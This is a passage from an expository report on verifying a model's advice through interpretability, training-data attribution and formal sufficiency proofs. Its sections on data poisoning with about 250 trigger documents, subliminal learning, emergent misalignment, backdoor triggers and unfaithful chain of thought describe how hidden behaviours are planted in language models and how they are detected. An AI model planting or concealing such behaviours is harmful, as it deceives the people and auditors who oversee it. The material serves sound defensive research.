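### Recognising a faulty step

Attribution graphs may also help detect bad inferences, which checking inputs can't catch. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) put transcoders into Llama 3.1 8B, had it solve problems step by step, and built an attribution graph for each step. They then trained a classifier to use statistics about each graph to predict whether the step was wrong. These statistics included the number of active features and how densely the arrows connected them.

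The table gives the chance, in percent, that a wrong step gets a higher error score than a correct one. Guessing would give 50.

| Task | Trained on the same task | Best method without graphs | Trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 45.8 to 61.6 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 55.1 to 69.6 |
| School maths in words (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 62.6 | 44.4 to 57.0 |

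The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but most of what the classifier learned was specific to one kind of problem. Training on all three tasks brought the GSM8K score back to 70.6, but this helps only if the verifier has labelled examples of the right kind of problem. To catch 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K, the method would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones.

In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct an error. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9, then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of first adding 7. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication, set it to zero and ran the step again. Llama then added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

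Graphs might also show whether a model used the steps it wrote, which tests on inputs may never establish. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words of the chain of thought and builds a graph for each sentence to look for unfaithful reasoning.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they go back over a step. This looks like doubt about that step, but the word may mean less than it appears to. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced one such "Wait" in a maths problem. The largest contributors were features that promote backtracking words, and the resulting graph had no features for checking a result or expressing uncertainty. However, the graph covers only what reasoning training added to the original model, so it might not show doubt computed by the original parts.

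### Measuring interactions between features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much features inside the model interact, without tracing a particular answer. It starts from compact proofs, which are short mathematical guarantees about how well a model performs. If features never interacted, a proof could treat each one separately and add up the results. The error caused by treating them separately can therefore serve as a measure of interaction.

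In an MLP, the calculation goes neuron by neuron. For each token, the researchers find the feature that contributes most to the neuron and treat what every other feature contributes as interaction. If i is the largest contributor and j is another feature, then, up to a constant,

I(i, j) = size of the neuron's output weights × |what j adds to the neuron's input|

They tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, using a crosscoder with 1,536 features. They averaged each pair's score over 10,000 tokens, then used a standard algorithm to sort all the features into 73 clusters by their interactions at one layer. One cluster held 17 features for the key objects in a sentence.

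To check whether the clusters made sense, they gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five other features belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Features with high scores therefore tend to have related meanings. The result does not show that these features jointly affect the output, and GPT-4o had also written the descriptions it was judging.

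The score can be above zero even when the four-run test shows no interaction. Suppose two features add 3 and 2 to the input of a neuron that outputs positive totals unchanged. The neuron's output is 5, the sum of the separate effects, but the score still includes the whole contribution of 2.

The score also depends on how the crosscoder divides up the activations. When the researchers trained the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature, that feature's average share of the input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The story-writing model hadn't changed, so at least part of the measured interaction came from the choice of features.

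Random removals are likely to miss rare triggers. But in a copy of the model trained to misbehave after a certain word, the trigger's tokens interacted more strongly than most others, even though the crosscoder's training data never included the trigger. However, the measure covers only MLPs in small models, and the guarantee for a whole model is still too loose to be useful.

### Steps the model doesn't write down

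Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) summarises newer work on the intermediate steps that models take without writing anything. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argues that Claude models have something that works similarly.

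The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words. For each layer, they compute

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

over later positions in the text and 1,000 prompts. Applying J to the activations at some point gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend, on average, to make the model say sooner or later.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

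The researchers also exchanged the patterns for the answers themselves, to test whether the "ant" pattern simply contained part of the pattern for "6". Exchanging the middle step took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, so the model apparently used "spider" to work out the answer.

A verifier can use this to find data points that the model supplied from memory and never wrote down. If the bridge assistant recalled a fatigue rate, the lens might reveal it, and a swap could test whether the advice depends on it. However, the tool handles only concepts that are single tokens, which rules out many technical terms and figures.

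A word can also appear in the lens without the model using it. The researchers showed Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

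A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked for the length of a line. These two comparisons used only eight and eleven passages, but they show that a list of critical inputs made with the lens could include inputs the model doesn't use and omit ones it does.

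### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs also have gaps. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer model. After they excluded the easiest cases, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of the rest. Error nodes account for the difference in each graph, but nobody can interpret them or trace them back further. When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show which words led to the refusal.

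Holding attention fixed causes another gap. When asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option (B), 1945. The graph traced "B" to the letter in front of the right option but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. If a form asked the bridge assistant to choose between "(A) keep closed" and "(B) reopen", a graph of this kind might lead back to the form but not to any record.

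Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since explained attention through pairs of features and added the explanation to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals that direct attention in a single run, without a replacement model.

Graphs also normally include only active features, although an inactive one can be the reason for an answer. In Haiku, recognising a famous name suppresses the "can't answer" features. Likewise, the bridge assistant might advise reopening because nothing in the file activated its "cracks" feature. The graph would omit that feature unless a researcher already suspected that it mattered and added it by hand.

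Even an accurate graph applies to only one prompt, and the features in it aren't always active on others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature that was active in all of them.

### Backups and rival circuits

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carries out an identifiable part of a computation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses logic gates to describe how paths in a circuit combine. In its experiments, OR gates usually joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

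As with backup records, removing one path into an OR gate doesn't change its output. A tester can reveal the backup by removing both paths and then restoring one. Restoring only one path has no effect on an AND gate, so the tester also needs to try removing one path while leaving the other intact.

Several circuits can also explain the same behaviour equally well. The bridge rule has two equivalent forms:

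reopen if (A AND B) OR C

reopen if (A OR C) AND (B OR C)

The two models give the same advice for all eight combinations of records, so no test that only removes records could tell them apart. The first model combines A and B in one feature, while the second combines each of them with C.

The difference could still matter on new files, where an unfamiliar layout might stop one feature from working. If the "A and B" feature fails in one model, a clear inspection report is still enough for it to advise reopening, but if the "A or C" feature fails in the other model, no set of records is enough. Patching individual features could reveal which model the verifier has, unless the model contains both circuits as backups for each other.

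A small circuit that reproduces the model's answer may also be a poor guide to the whole model. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the model's most probable next words. A researcher who studied only that part would leave most of the network unexamined.

### Which findings carry over

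Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state exactly which causal question they are asking and whether their evidence can answer it. A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence rules out all the alternatives that matter. Often the evidence leaves several explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish, like the two bridge circuits.

They sort questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

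| Question | Bridge example |
|---|---|
| Do X and Y go together? | A probe can tell from the activations whether the calibration record is valid. |
| Does changing X change Y? | Patching those activations changes the advice on the files tested. |
| In this case, would changing X have changed Y? | With an expired record, the assistant would have advised keeping this bridge closed. |

Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues think researchers often ignore this, and that doing so helps explain why findings fail on new data. They cite probes that accurately predict a behaviour, even though pushing the activations in the same direction doesn't reliably change it. They also cite circuits that account for a behaviour on test prompts but not on other kinds of prompt.

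They propose stating the assumptions under which a finding should carry over. For example, some newer autoencoders provably recover separate concepts, up to their order and scale, if the training examples vary those concepts in enough different ways. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, the method can't separate them. Similarly, if every file with a normal strain reading also has a valid calibration record, no analysis of those files can show whether the assistant uses one or both. A tester would have to write files in which the two differ.

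A verifier is in a better position than the three levels might suggest, because they can answer the question about this bridge directly by running the same file again with one record changed. A doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. Predicting what the assistant will do with next month's file still depends on the assumptions, and nobody knows how to confirm all of them for a large model.

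### Full understanding or partial evidence

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out the more ambitious goal of a proof about a model's performance tight enough to show that people understand the model entirely. Supporters of what Joshi and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability prefer to choose a measurable task and keep whatever methods improve the results. Joshi and colleagues accept that such methods can be useful, but argue that no one can expect success on a test to continue elsewhere without making causal assumptions.

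Human language may also limit how completely people can understand a model. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model could use distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers might locate such a pattern, change it and measure the effects without being able to say what it represents. Their formal argument shows only that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. They acknowledge that whether trained models use any that people can't describe is an open empirical question. A verifier could cope with some of these patterns without understanding them, because tracing one back to the strain reading and the calibration record would show that both need checking.

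A verifier needs to understand less about a model to add a record to the list of critical inputs than to leave one off. Finding one route from the record to the advice, and confirming it by experiment in the original model, is enough to add it. A verifier who leaves a record off because of what the internals show must be confident that no other route exists, including routes through error nodes, attention or a backup. Current methods can justify adding a record in some cases, but justifying an omission would take something close to the complete understanding that the ambitious researchers are aiming for.

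## Tracing behaviour to training examples

Looking inside the bridge assistant might reveal that it recalled a fatigue rate for the steel, but not where it learned the figure. The verifier can check the figure's source if it was an engineering handbook, but if it was a forum post that dozens of websites copied, the copies only appear to be independent support because they all repeat one anonymous author.

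Models learn habits as well as facts from training. Suppose the assistant tends to overlook expired calibration records because of its training. Removing documents from the bridge file won't reveal the cause. The verifier would have to find the examples that taught the habit, a task researchers call *training data attribution*. There may be very few or very many of these examples, and they may look harmless.

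### Few examples, or innocent ones

In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants examples in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) trained models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

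Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite case in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same original model on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the second model started from a different original model, so the lists carried a signal that only a closely related model picked up. A person reading the lists would find nothing about owls. The influence was probably spread over thousands of lists, so removing one would have changed little.

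Searching the training data for suspicious text could miss both the 250 documents and the number lists. Attribution methods instead start from the behaviour and look for the training examples that influenced it.

### The influence function

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, which is called *leave-one-out retraining*. This is exact, but *Concept-TRAK* (2025) notes that it takes far too much computation for a large model. The *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. *Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) gives the standard derivation. Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise L(θ), the average loss over n examples, where loss measures how badly the model predicts an example.

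1. Give one example z a little extra weight ε. Training now minimises L(θ) + ε × (loss on z).
2. At the old minimum, the slope of L was zero. The extra weight adds a slope of εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z, so the parameters have to move until the total slope is zero again.
3. The *Hessian* H, a table of second derivatives, gives the change in the slope of L as the parameters move. A small move Δθ changes the slope by HΔθ. Setting HΔθ + εg = 0 gives Δθ = −εH⁻¹g.
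4. Multiply this move by the gradient of the output f that the verifier cares about:

change in f ≈ −ε ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n.

The formula can be checked on a small model with one parameter, trained on the readings 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. If the loss is half the squared error, the best value is the mean, 3. Here H is 1, and g for the last reading is 3 − 7 = −4. The formula predicts that removing this reading changes the parameter by −4/5, to 2.2. Retraining on the other four gives 2. The predicted change is too small because the formula treats removing a fifth of the data as a tiny change. This particular error shrinks as the dataset grows.

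### What the Hessian costs

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. The formula also needs a gradient for every training example.

One common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with about 32 million. Another method, TRAK, uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. *Concept-TRAK* explains that this lets researchers store the gradients and reuse them for later questions. The crudest shortcut leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients.

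The derivation also assumes that training stopped at a minimum and that a slight change in the data would lead to a nearby one. Neither is a safe assumption for a neural network. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that estimates from these lower-compute methods have often agreed poorly with retraining. Researchers have derived corrections with guaranteed accuracy for *convex* problems, where the loss has a single valley, but training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

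### Retraining on subsets and differentiating through training

*Datamodels* avoids the Hessian by retraining many times. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, record the output of interest for each model, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the output from the list of examples used. *ContextCite* fits the same kind of surrogate to a prompt, but here every run requires training a new model. The method is practical for small image classifiers but not for a frontier model.

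MAGIC, a newer method by Ilyas and Engstrom, differentiates through the whole training run. It works backwards through every update to find how the model's output depends on the weight given to each training example. This takes about as much computation as training the model, but it yields the scores for all the examples at once. Chen and colleagues say it predicts the effect of removing examples almost perfectly. The method needs smooth updates and fixed randomness, so that the same data always produce the same model.

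MAGIC needs a separate backward pass, or *replay*, for each output. Chen and colleagues use fewer replays by having each one measure a weighted combination of outputs, then estimating the individual scores from these combinations. They offer two ways of choosing the weights. MAGE is designed to minimise total error, which favours outputs with large scores, while SPELL gives every output equal importance. Both did better than the available alternatives on a small image network and a 92-million-parameter language model. Using fewer replays helps a developer who audits thousands of outputs, but not a verifier checking one conclusion about one bridge, since that takes only one replay with MAGIC.

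### Two pages with the same figure

Even an exact derivative can badly underestimate the effect of duplicates. Suppose two web pages give the same fatigue rate in slightly different words, in units where the rate is 1. A model with one parameter θ learns the rate by minimising

0.05θ² + ½w₁(θ − 1)² + ½w₂(θ − 1)²

The first term is *weight decay*, a common penalty that keeps parameters near zero unless the data pull them away. The weights w₁ and w₂ are 1 when the pages are in the training set and 0 when they aren't. The minimum is at

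θ = (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + 0.1)

| Pages removed | θ after retraining | Actual drop | Drop predicted by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | | |
| One | 0.909 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Both | 0 | 0.952 | 0.045 |

The model learned the rate entirely from these two pages, yet each appears to have almost no effect. The influence estimate for the pair is 21 times too small. MAGIC would give the same estimate, because the derivative is already exact here. Retraining without each page in turn and adding the two effects gives 0.087, which is still 11 times too small. The same redundancy made every record in the bridge file score zero, but here the other source of the information could be anywhere among billions of documents.

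Synergy causes the opposite error. Suppose one text names the grade of steel in the bridge, another gives the fatigue rate for that grade, and the model needs both to supply the figure. If either text is removed, the model can no longer supply it, so leave-one-out retraining gives each text full credit, and the two scores add up to twice the real effect.

### Predicting the removal of a whole group

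The verifier would do better to ask directly about groups of pages, such as whether the assistant would still give this rate if training had excluded every page that copied it. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) presents a method for such questions. In one of its examples, a model produces something that resembles an artist's work, and someone wants to know how likely the model would have been to do so without any of that artist's work in its training data.

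In Gunn's method, each training example has a dial for removing it, just as a piece of text in a prompt can. The developer repeats the training many times, each time nudging all the dials in a new random direction and tracking how the trained parameters respond. The calculation includes higher-order derivatives, which capture the joint effects of several examples. When someone later names a set of examples and a measurement, a program uses the stored results to predict what the measurement would be without those examples. The measurement doesn't have to be chosen in advance, as it does with MAGIC.

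The guarantee rests on stability, the condition that Liaw and colleagues later adapted to prompts. For a set of d examples, Gunn proves that

error ≤ ε × α(4√d)

with probability 1 − δ, after about log(1/δ)/ε² training runs. The function α depends on how quickly the higher-order terms shrink, and it grows with the number of removed examples. Liaw and colleagues restate the result for k arbitrary sets, which need about

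log(k) / ε²

training runs. The logarithm appears because all k predictions have to succeed. Each one's chance of failure must therefore be k times smaller, and the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of that.

These formulas leave out large constants. With the settings in Gunn's proof, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of any failure, 1,000 sets would need about 170,000 training runs, compared with 1,000 for retraining once per set. With these settings, the guaranteed version saves runs only above roughly 240,000 sets, and it has to store the model from every run.

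In practice, far fewer stored runs may be enough. Gunn trained a tiny language model on a list of names and estimated how well it would have predicted "max" if trained without the 18 names that contain an "x". With 500 stored runs, predictions that included higher-order terms were more accurate than first-order ones. The terms also shrank quickly, as stability requires. Gunn presents the experiments as a proof of concept and did not test whether stability holds for larger models and datasets.

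The guarantee would not cover the example of the two web pages. Terms there are about 0.67 times as large at each order as at the previous one, but for two removals the theorem requires a ratio of at most 1/(4√2), or about 0.18. With terms up to the third order, the predicted drop is 0.13 instead of 0.952. The example exaggerates the problem, because the model trains to an exact minimum and learns only from those two pages. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, which may make it more stable. But a verifier might ask about a fact that a model knows only from a handful of copies, and such a fact would make a better test than 18 names.

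### Redundant and synergistic photographs

Butler and colleagues looked for coupling between training examples by applying ProxySPEX, their method for finding interactions in prompts, to CIFAR-10. This standard dataset has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and birds. They used results from 300,000 models that Ilyas and colleagues had already trained, each on a random half of the photographs. For each of 60 test images, they measured how far a model's score for the correct class exceeded its highest score for a wrong class.

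The redundant groups ProxySPEX found consisted of photographs that closely resembled each other and the test image. The synergistic groups were more varied and sometimes mixed classes. Butler and colleagues suggest that the photographs in a synergistic group together shape the boundary between two classes in a way that none could alone.

The evidence for this is mostly pictures that look plausible but don't test whether removing a group has the predicted effect. Fifty thousand photographs form about 1.25 billion pairs, so even with 300,000 models, the important pairs can be found only if they are rare and also show up in simpler effects. Groups can also be mislabelled. For one picture of a frog, the top "synergistic" group contained redundant photographs of birds, because larger interactions distorted the score.

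Training on random halves of the data has the same weakness as masking half of a prompt, because very few runs leave out every member of a large group. With 250 poisoned documents, a random half would almost always keep more than 100, which might still be enough to plant the behaviour. The retrained models could all misbehave the same way, and comparing them wouldn't reveal why.

### From one answer to a habit

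An influence function explains a single output, but a habit such as flattery can appear in many different wordings. Its scores also tend to favour training examples that share words with the output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple keyword search matched or beat influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

Their alternative is to measure an example's influence on a direction v in the model's activations, such as one that a probe associates with malice. In the influence formula, they replace the gradient of the output with the gradient of

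v · (activations on a test prompt)

They tested this on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, which covered extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken maths. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, trained again, and had another language model rate the "evil" of the resulting model from 0 to 100.

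Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the rating, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% often produced a worse model than training on everything. According to Kowal and colleagues' summary for FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study, training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1%, while training on the selected part produced about 10%. The other examples apparently diluted the effect. An auditor who tested only the model trained on the full dataset might have dismissed the 1% as noise.

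The study also compared faster approximations. The simplest, called Vector Filter, ignores training altogether and scores an example by how strongly it activates the direction v. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The first two figures do not include computing the inverse Hessian. At the same speed, an influence function would take about 37 years to score a billion documents, and Vector Filter would take nearly two.

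The fast methods worked best when the training examples resembled the behaviour. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mistaken maths, which teaches malice even though the examples contain none. Number lists that transmit a love of owls would presumably be at least as hard for it.

Vector Filter did well on real data, however. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful to a developer choosing data, but less useful to a verifier, because a filter can remove enough bad examples to improve a model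 without finding all of those that matter.

Kowal and colleagues also report that a variant based on crosscoder features found examples that planted a hidden trigger, without being given the trigger. That would help with poisoning, where the verifier doesn't know which behaviour to ask about.

### Which words in the example mattered

After tracing a behaviour to a long document, a verifier still has to find which sentence in it influenced the behaviour. A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the tokens, so the influence formula splits into a score for each token. Yu and colleagues argue that these scores are unreliable. Words in a text depend on each other, so a token's score also includes effects of the words around it.

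Their correction inserts a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of the model and calculates influence on its features, which overlap less than words do. They then trace each influential feature back to the tokens that activated it. Changing the order of the derivatives lets them do this in one backward pass instead of one per feature, which is 10 to 20 times faster.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, using medical and general questions. It identified influential features better than choosing the most active or most often active ones, though these are fairly weak baselines. The features are only approximately independent, and the calculation covers only the layers after the autoencoder. A more direct test would be to delete the highlighted sentences, retrain the model and see whether its answer changed.

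### Checking the estimates

The usual test of an attribution method is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on the rest each time, and compare the actual changes in output with the predicted ones:

score = rank correlation between predicted and actual changes

A rank correlation measures only the order of the effects, so a method whose estimates were all 21 times too small could still get a perfect score of 1.

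Random subsets are also the wrong test for duplicates. If each subset leaves out 1% of the examples, two particular copies are both missing about once in 10,000 subsets. A method could therefore score very well and still fail on the two web pages. Gunn similarly argues that methods that add up the influences of single examples may work for random removals but not for removals of many closely related examples.

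Kowal and colleagues' test is closer to what a verifier needs, because it removes the examples the method ranks highest, retrains the model, and checks whether the behaviour weakens. If the behaviour persists, either the ranking is wrong or lower-ranked examples are enough to produce it. Grouping near-copies and removing each group as a unit would help distinguish these explanations. The retraining also needs a control, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

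All these checks require retraining, so researchers have mostly run them on small models or on *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. They have much less evidence about the long first stage of training, where a model learns most of its facts.

### Without the training data

An outsider who uses a commercial model can't do any of this, because they have neither the training examples nor the model's gradients. With downloaded weights, they could compute gradients for any text they suspect, such as a handbook page, but they wouldn't know whether the model trained on it. They would also need a sample of the training data to estimate the Hessian. A high score would show only that the page could have taught the model the figure.

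Companies that fine-tune an open model on their own examples can trace its behaviour more easily, since they hold that part of the data and can retrain the model. They can also run Vector Filter before training starts. However, they can't trace what the model learned before fine-tuning to specific examples.

With a scheme like Gunn's, an outside verifier could ask the developer how the advice would change without any text from a certain publisher, and the developer could answer without releasing the data. But the verifier would have to trust the developer to search thoroughly for copies of that text and report the result honestly.

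The outsider can still test what the model remembers. They can ask the bridge assistant for the fatigue rate with no files attached and compare the answer with a published standard. They can also put a different rate in the file and see whether the advice changes. If the assistant follows the file, supplying a checked figure may be enough to override the remembered one. Habits are harder to test this way because the outsider has to guess which habit to look for, and a planted one may appear only after a trigger they have never seen.

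## Proving that a set of inputs is enough

Putting a different fatigue rate in the bridge file tests only one alternative. The assistant might ignore that rate but respond to another, or to the same rate combined with an expired calibration record. Unlike an attribution score, a proof can give certainty about every alternative within a stated range. For example, it could show that no change to the other records within that range would alter the advice as long as the inspection report stays the same. The verifier could then check only the report.

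### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Let x be the actual input and x′ any alternative within the range. A set S of inputs is *sufficient* if

decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ that matches x on S

A set T is *contrastive* if

decision(x′) ≠ decision(x) for some x′ that matches x everywhere outside T

Either kind of set is *minimal* if it no longer qualifies when it loses any one of its members.

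In the bridge example, each record can be good or bad. The original rule was to reopen the bridge if A (the strain reading) and B (the calibration record) are both good, or if C (the inspection report) is good. So C alone is enough, and so are A and B together. The advice changes only if C is bad and at least one of A and B is also bad. The alternative rule requires C and at least one of A and B to be good.

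| | Original rule | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {C}, {A, B} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Minimal contrastive sets | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C}, {A, B} |

The two rules had the same Shapley values, but here their lists are swapped.

Every contrastive set shares at least one member with every sufficient set. If the two had no member in common, some change to the contrastive set would alter the decision while leaving the sufficient set untouched. This is impossible, because the decision cannot change while the sufficient set stays the same.

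The verifier has therefore checked enough records once they have checked at least one from every contrastive set. Under the original rule, checking only A isn't enough, because B and C could both be false. Checking C alone is enough. If nobody can reach the inspector who wrote C, the verifier can check A and B instead.

The smallest contrastive set also shows how many records have to be wrong before the advice can change. That number is two under the original rule and one under the alternative. Two is less reassuring if A and C share a source.

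The verifier needs only one sufficient set, not a complete list of critical inputs. Suppose a conclusion requires ten facts, and the file has two interchangeable records for each. The file then contains 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, but the verifier only has to check the ten records in any one of them.

### Freeing one input at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, find a minimal sufficient set with the help of a neural-network verifier. This is a program that takes a network and a range of inputs, and either proves that the decision can't change within the range or finds a case where it does. The word *solver* avoids confusion with the person checking the records. The method works as follows:

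1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Take one input and let it vary within the range, together with all the inputs freed so far.
3. Ask the solver whether any combination of these values changes the decision.
4. If none does, leave the input free. If one does, fix the input again and save the combination as a counterexample.
5. Repeat for each remaining input. The inputs that are still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient set.

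In the bridge example, suppose the program takes the records in the order A, B, C. It can free A and then B, because C alone is enough, but it has to keep C, so the result is {C}. If the order is C, A, B, the program frees C first and then has to keep both A and B. The counterexample for A is a file in which A and C are bad, and the one for B is a file in which B and C are bad, so this run also finds both contrastive sets.

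Removing any input from either result would leave a set that isn't enough, but only {C} has the fewest inputs possible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls the first property subset-minimal and the second cardinally minimal.

Step 2 lets the freed inputs vary together. If the program tested each record with the other two fixed, it would free all three, which is the mistake leave-one-out makes. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn in *FAME* that two inputs can be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical".

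Wu and colleagues tried VeriX on small networks that classify images. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by up to 5%. The average set had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to find. Finding a set for traffic signs took 854 seconds, even though each pixel could change by only 0.5%. VeriX freed the least influential pixels first. When it freed them in random order, the sets for digits grew to 294 pixels.

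Some of the sets included blank background. In a picture of a "2", white pixels in certain empty places could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3", so the network's answer depends on those places being blank. A person choosing the important parts of the picture would probably have picked only the strokes.

The result depends heavily on the range. For one picture of a zero, every pixel could vary freely within a range of 1%, because no change that small could alter the decision. As with gradients, small changes don't cover a report that wrongly says "clear", so a verifier needs a range that includes the mistakes that could have happened. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work on text that lets each word vary among its closest alternatives. That range covers a swapped word but not a whole report with different findings.

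### How a solver proves it, and how fast

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a simple kind of proof with a network that has three inputs, set to 0, 1 and 1. The solver fixes the second and third and lets the first vary between 0 and 1. One neuron computes twice the first input, plus twice the second, plus the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. The solver calculates such ranges layer by layer until it reaches the output, where the score for one class must lie between 15 and 22 and the other between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so varying the first input can't change the decision.

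Calculating with ranges can be too cautious because it allows for combinations that may never occur, such as two neurons reaching their highest values at the same time. An exact solver avoids this by splitting the problem into cases, which can take far longer. On the digits, Wu and colleagues found that a faster, cautious solver took 106 seconds instead of 175 but kept 331 pixels instead of 181. The larger set is still sufficient, so the cautious solver gives the verifier more to check but doesn't make the result unsafe.

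Bassan and colleagues save time by merging similar neurons to make a smaller network. If a set of inputs is sufficient for the smaller network, it is provably sufficient for the original. In a simplified version of their example, fixing only the third input gives output ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59 in the merged network. These overlap, so they don't show whether the third input is sufficient. After the program separates one of the merged neurons, the ranges narrow to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the third input is sufficient.

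They tested this on three image datasets. The weights in this table are calculated from the layer sizes they list, and the times are averages per image.

| Dataset | Approximate weights | Original network | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 400,000 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 4.2 million | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 600,000 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

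Each traffic sign image took nearly three hours, even with merging. The traffic sign network is much smaller than the one for CIFAR-10, but the range was ten times wider. An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 1,900 times as many weights as the largest network in the table.

Another way to save time is to free many inputs at once. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which tests batches of inputs and splits a batch in half when it fails. FAME goes further by calculating how much each input could reduce the winning class's lead. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, the lead is 10 points over one rival and 20 over another:

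| Input | Possible loss against first rival | Possible loss against second rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

FAME frees input 3 first because freeing it uses up the smallest share of either lead. It can also free input 1, which brings the possible losses to 5 and 11. Freeing input 2 as well would raise the first loss to 12, which is more than the lead of 10, so input 2 stays fixed.

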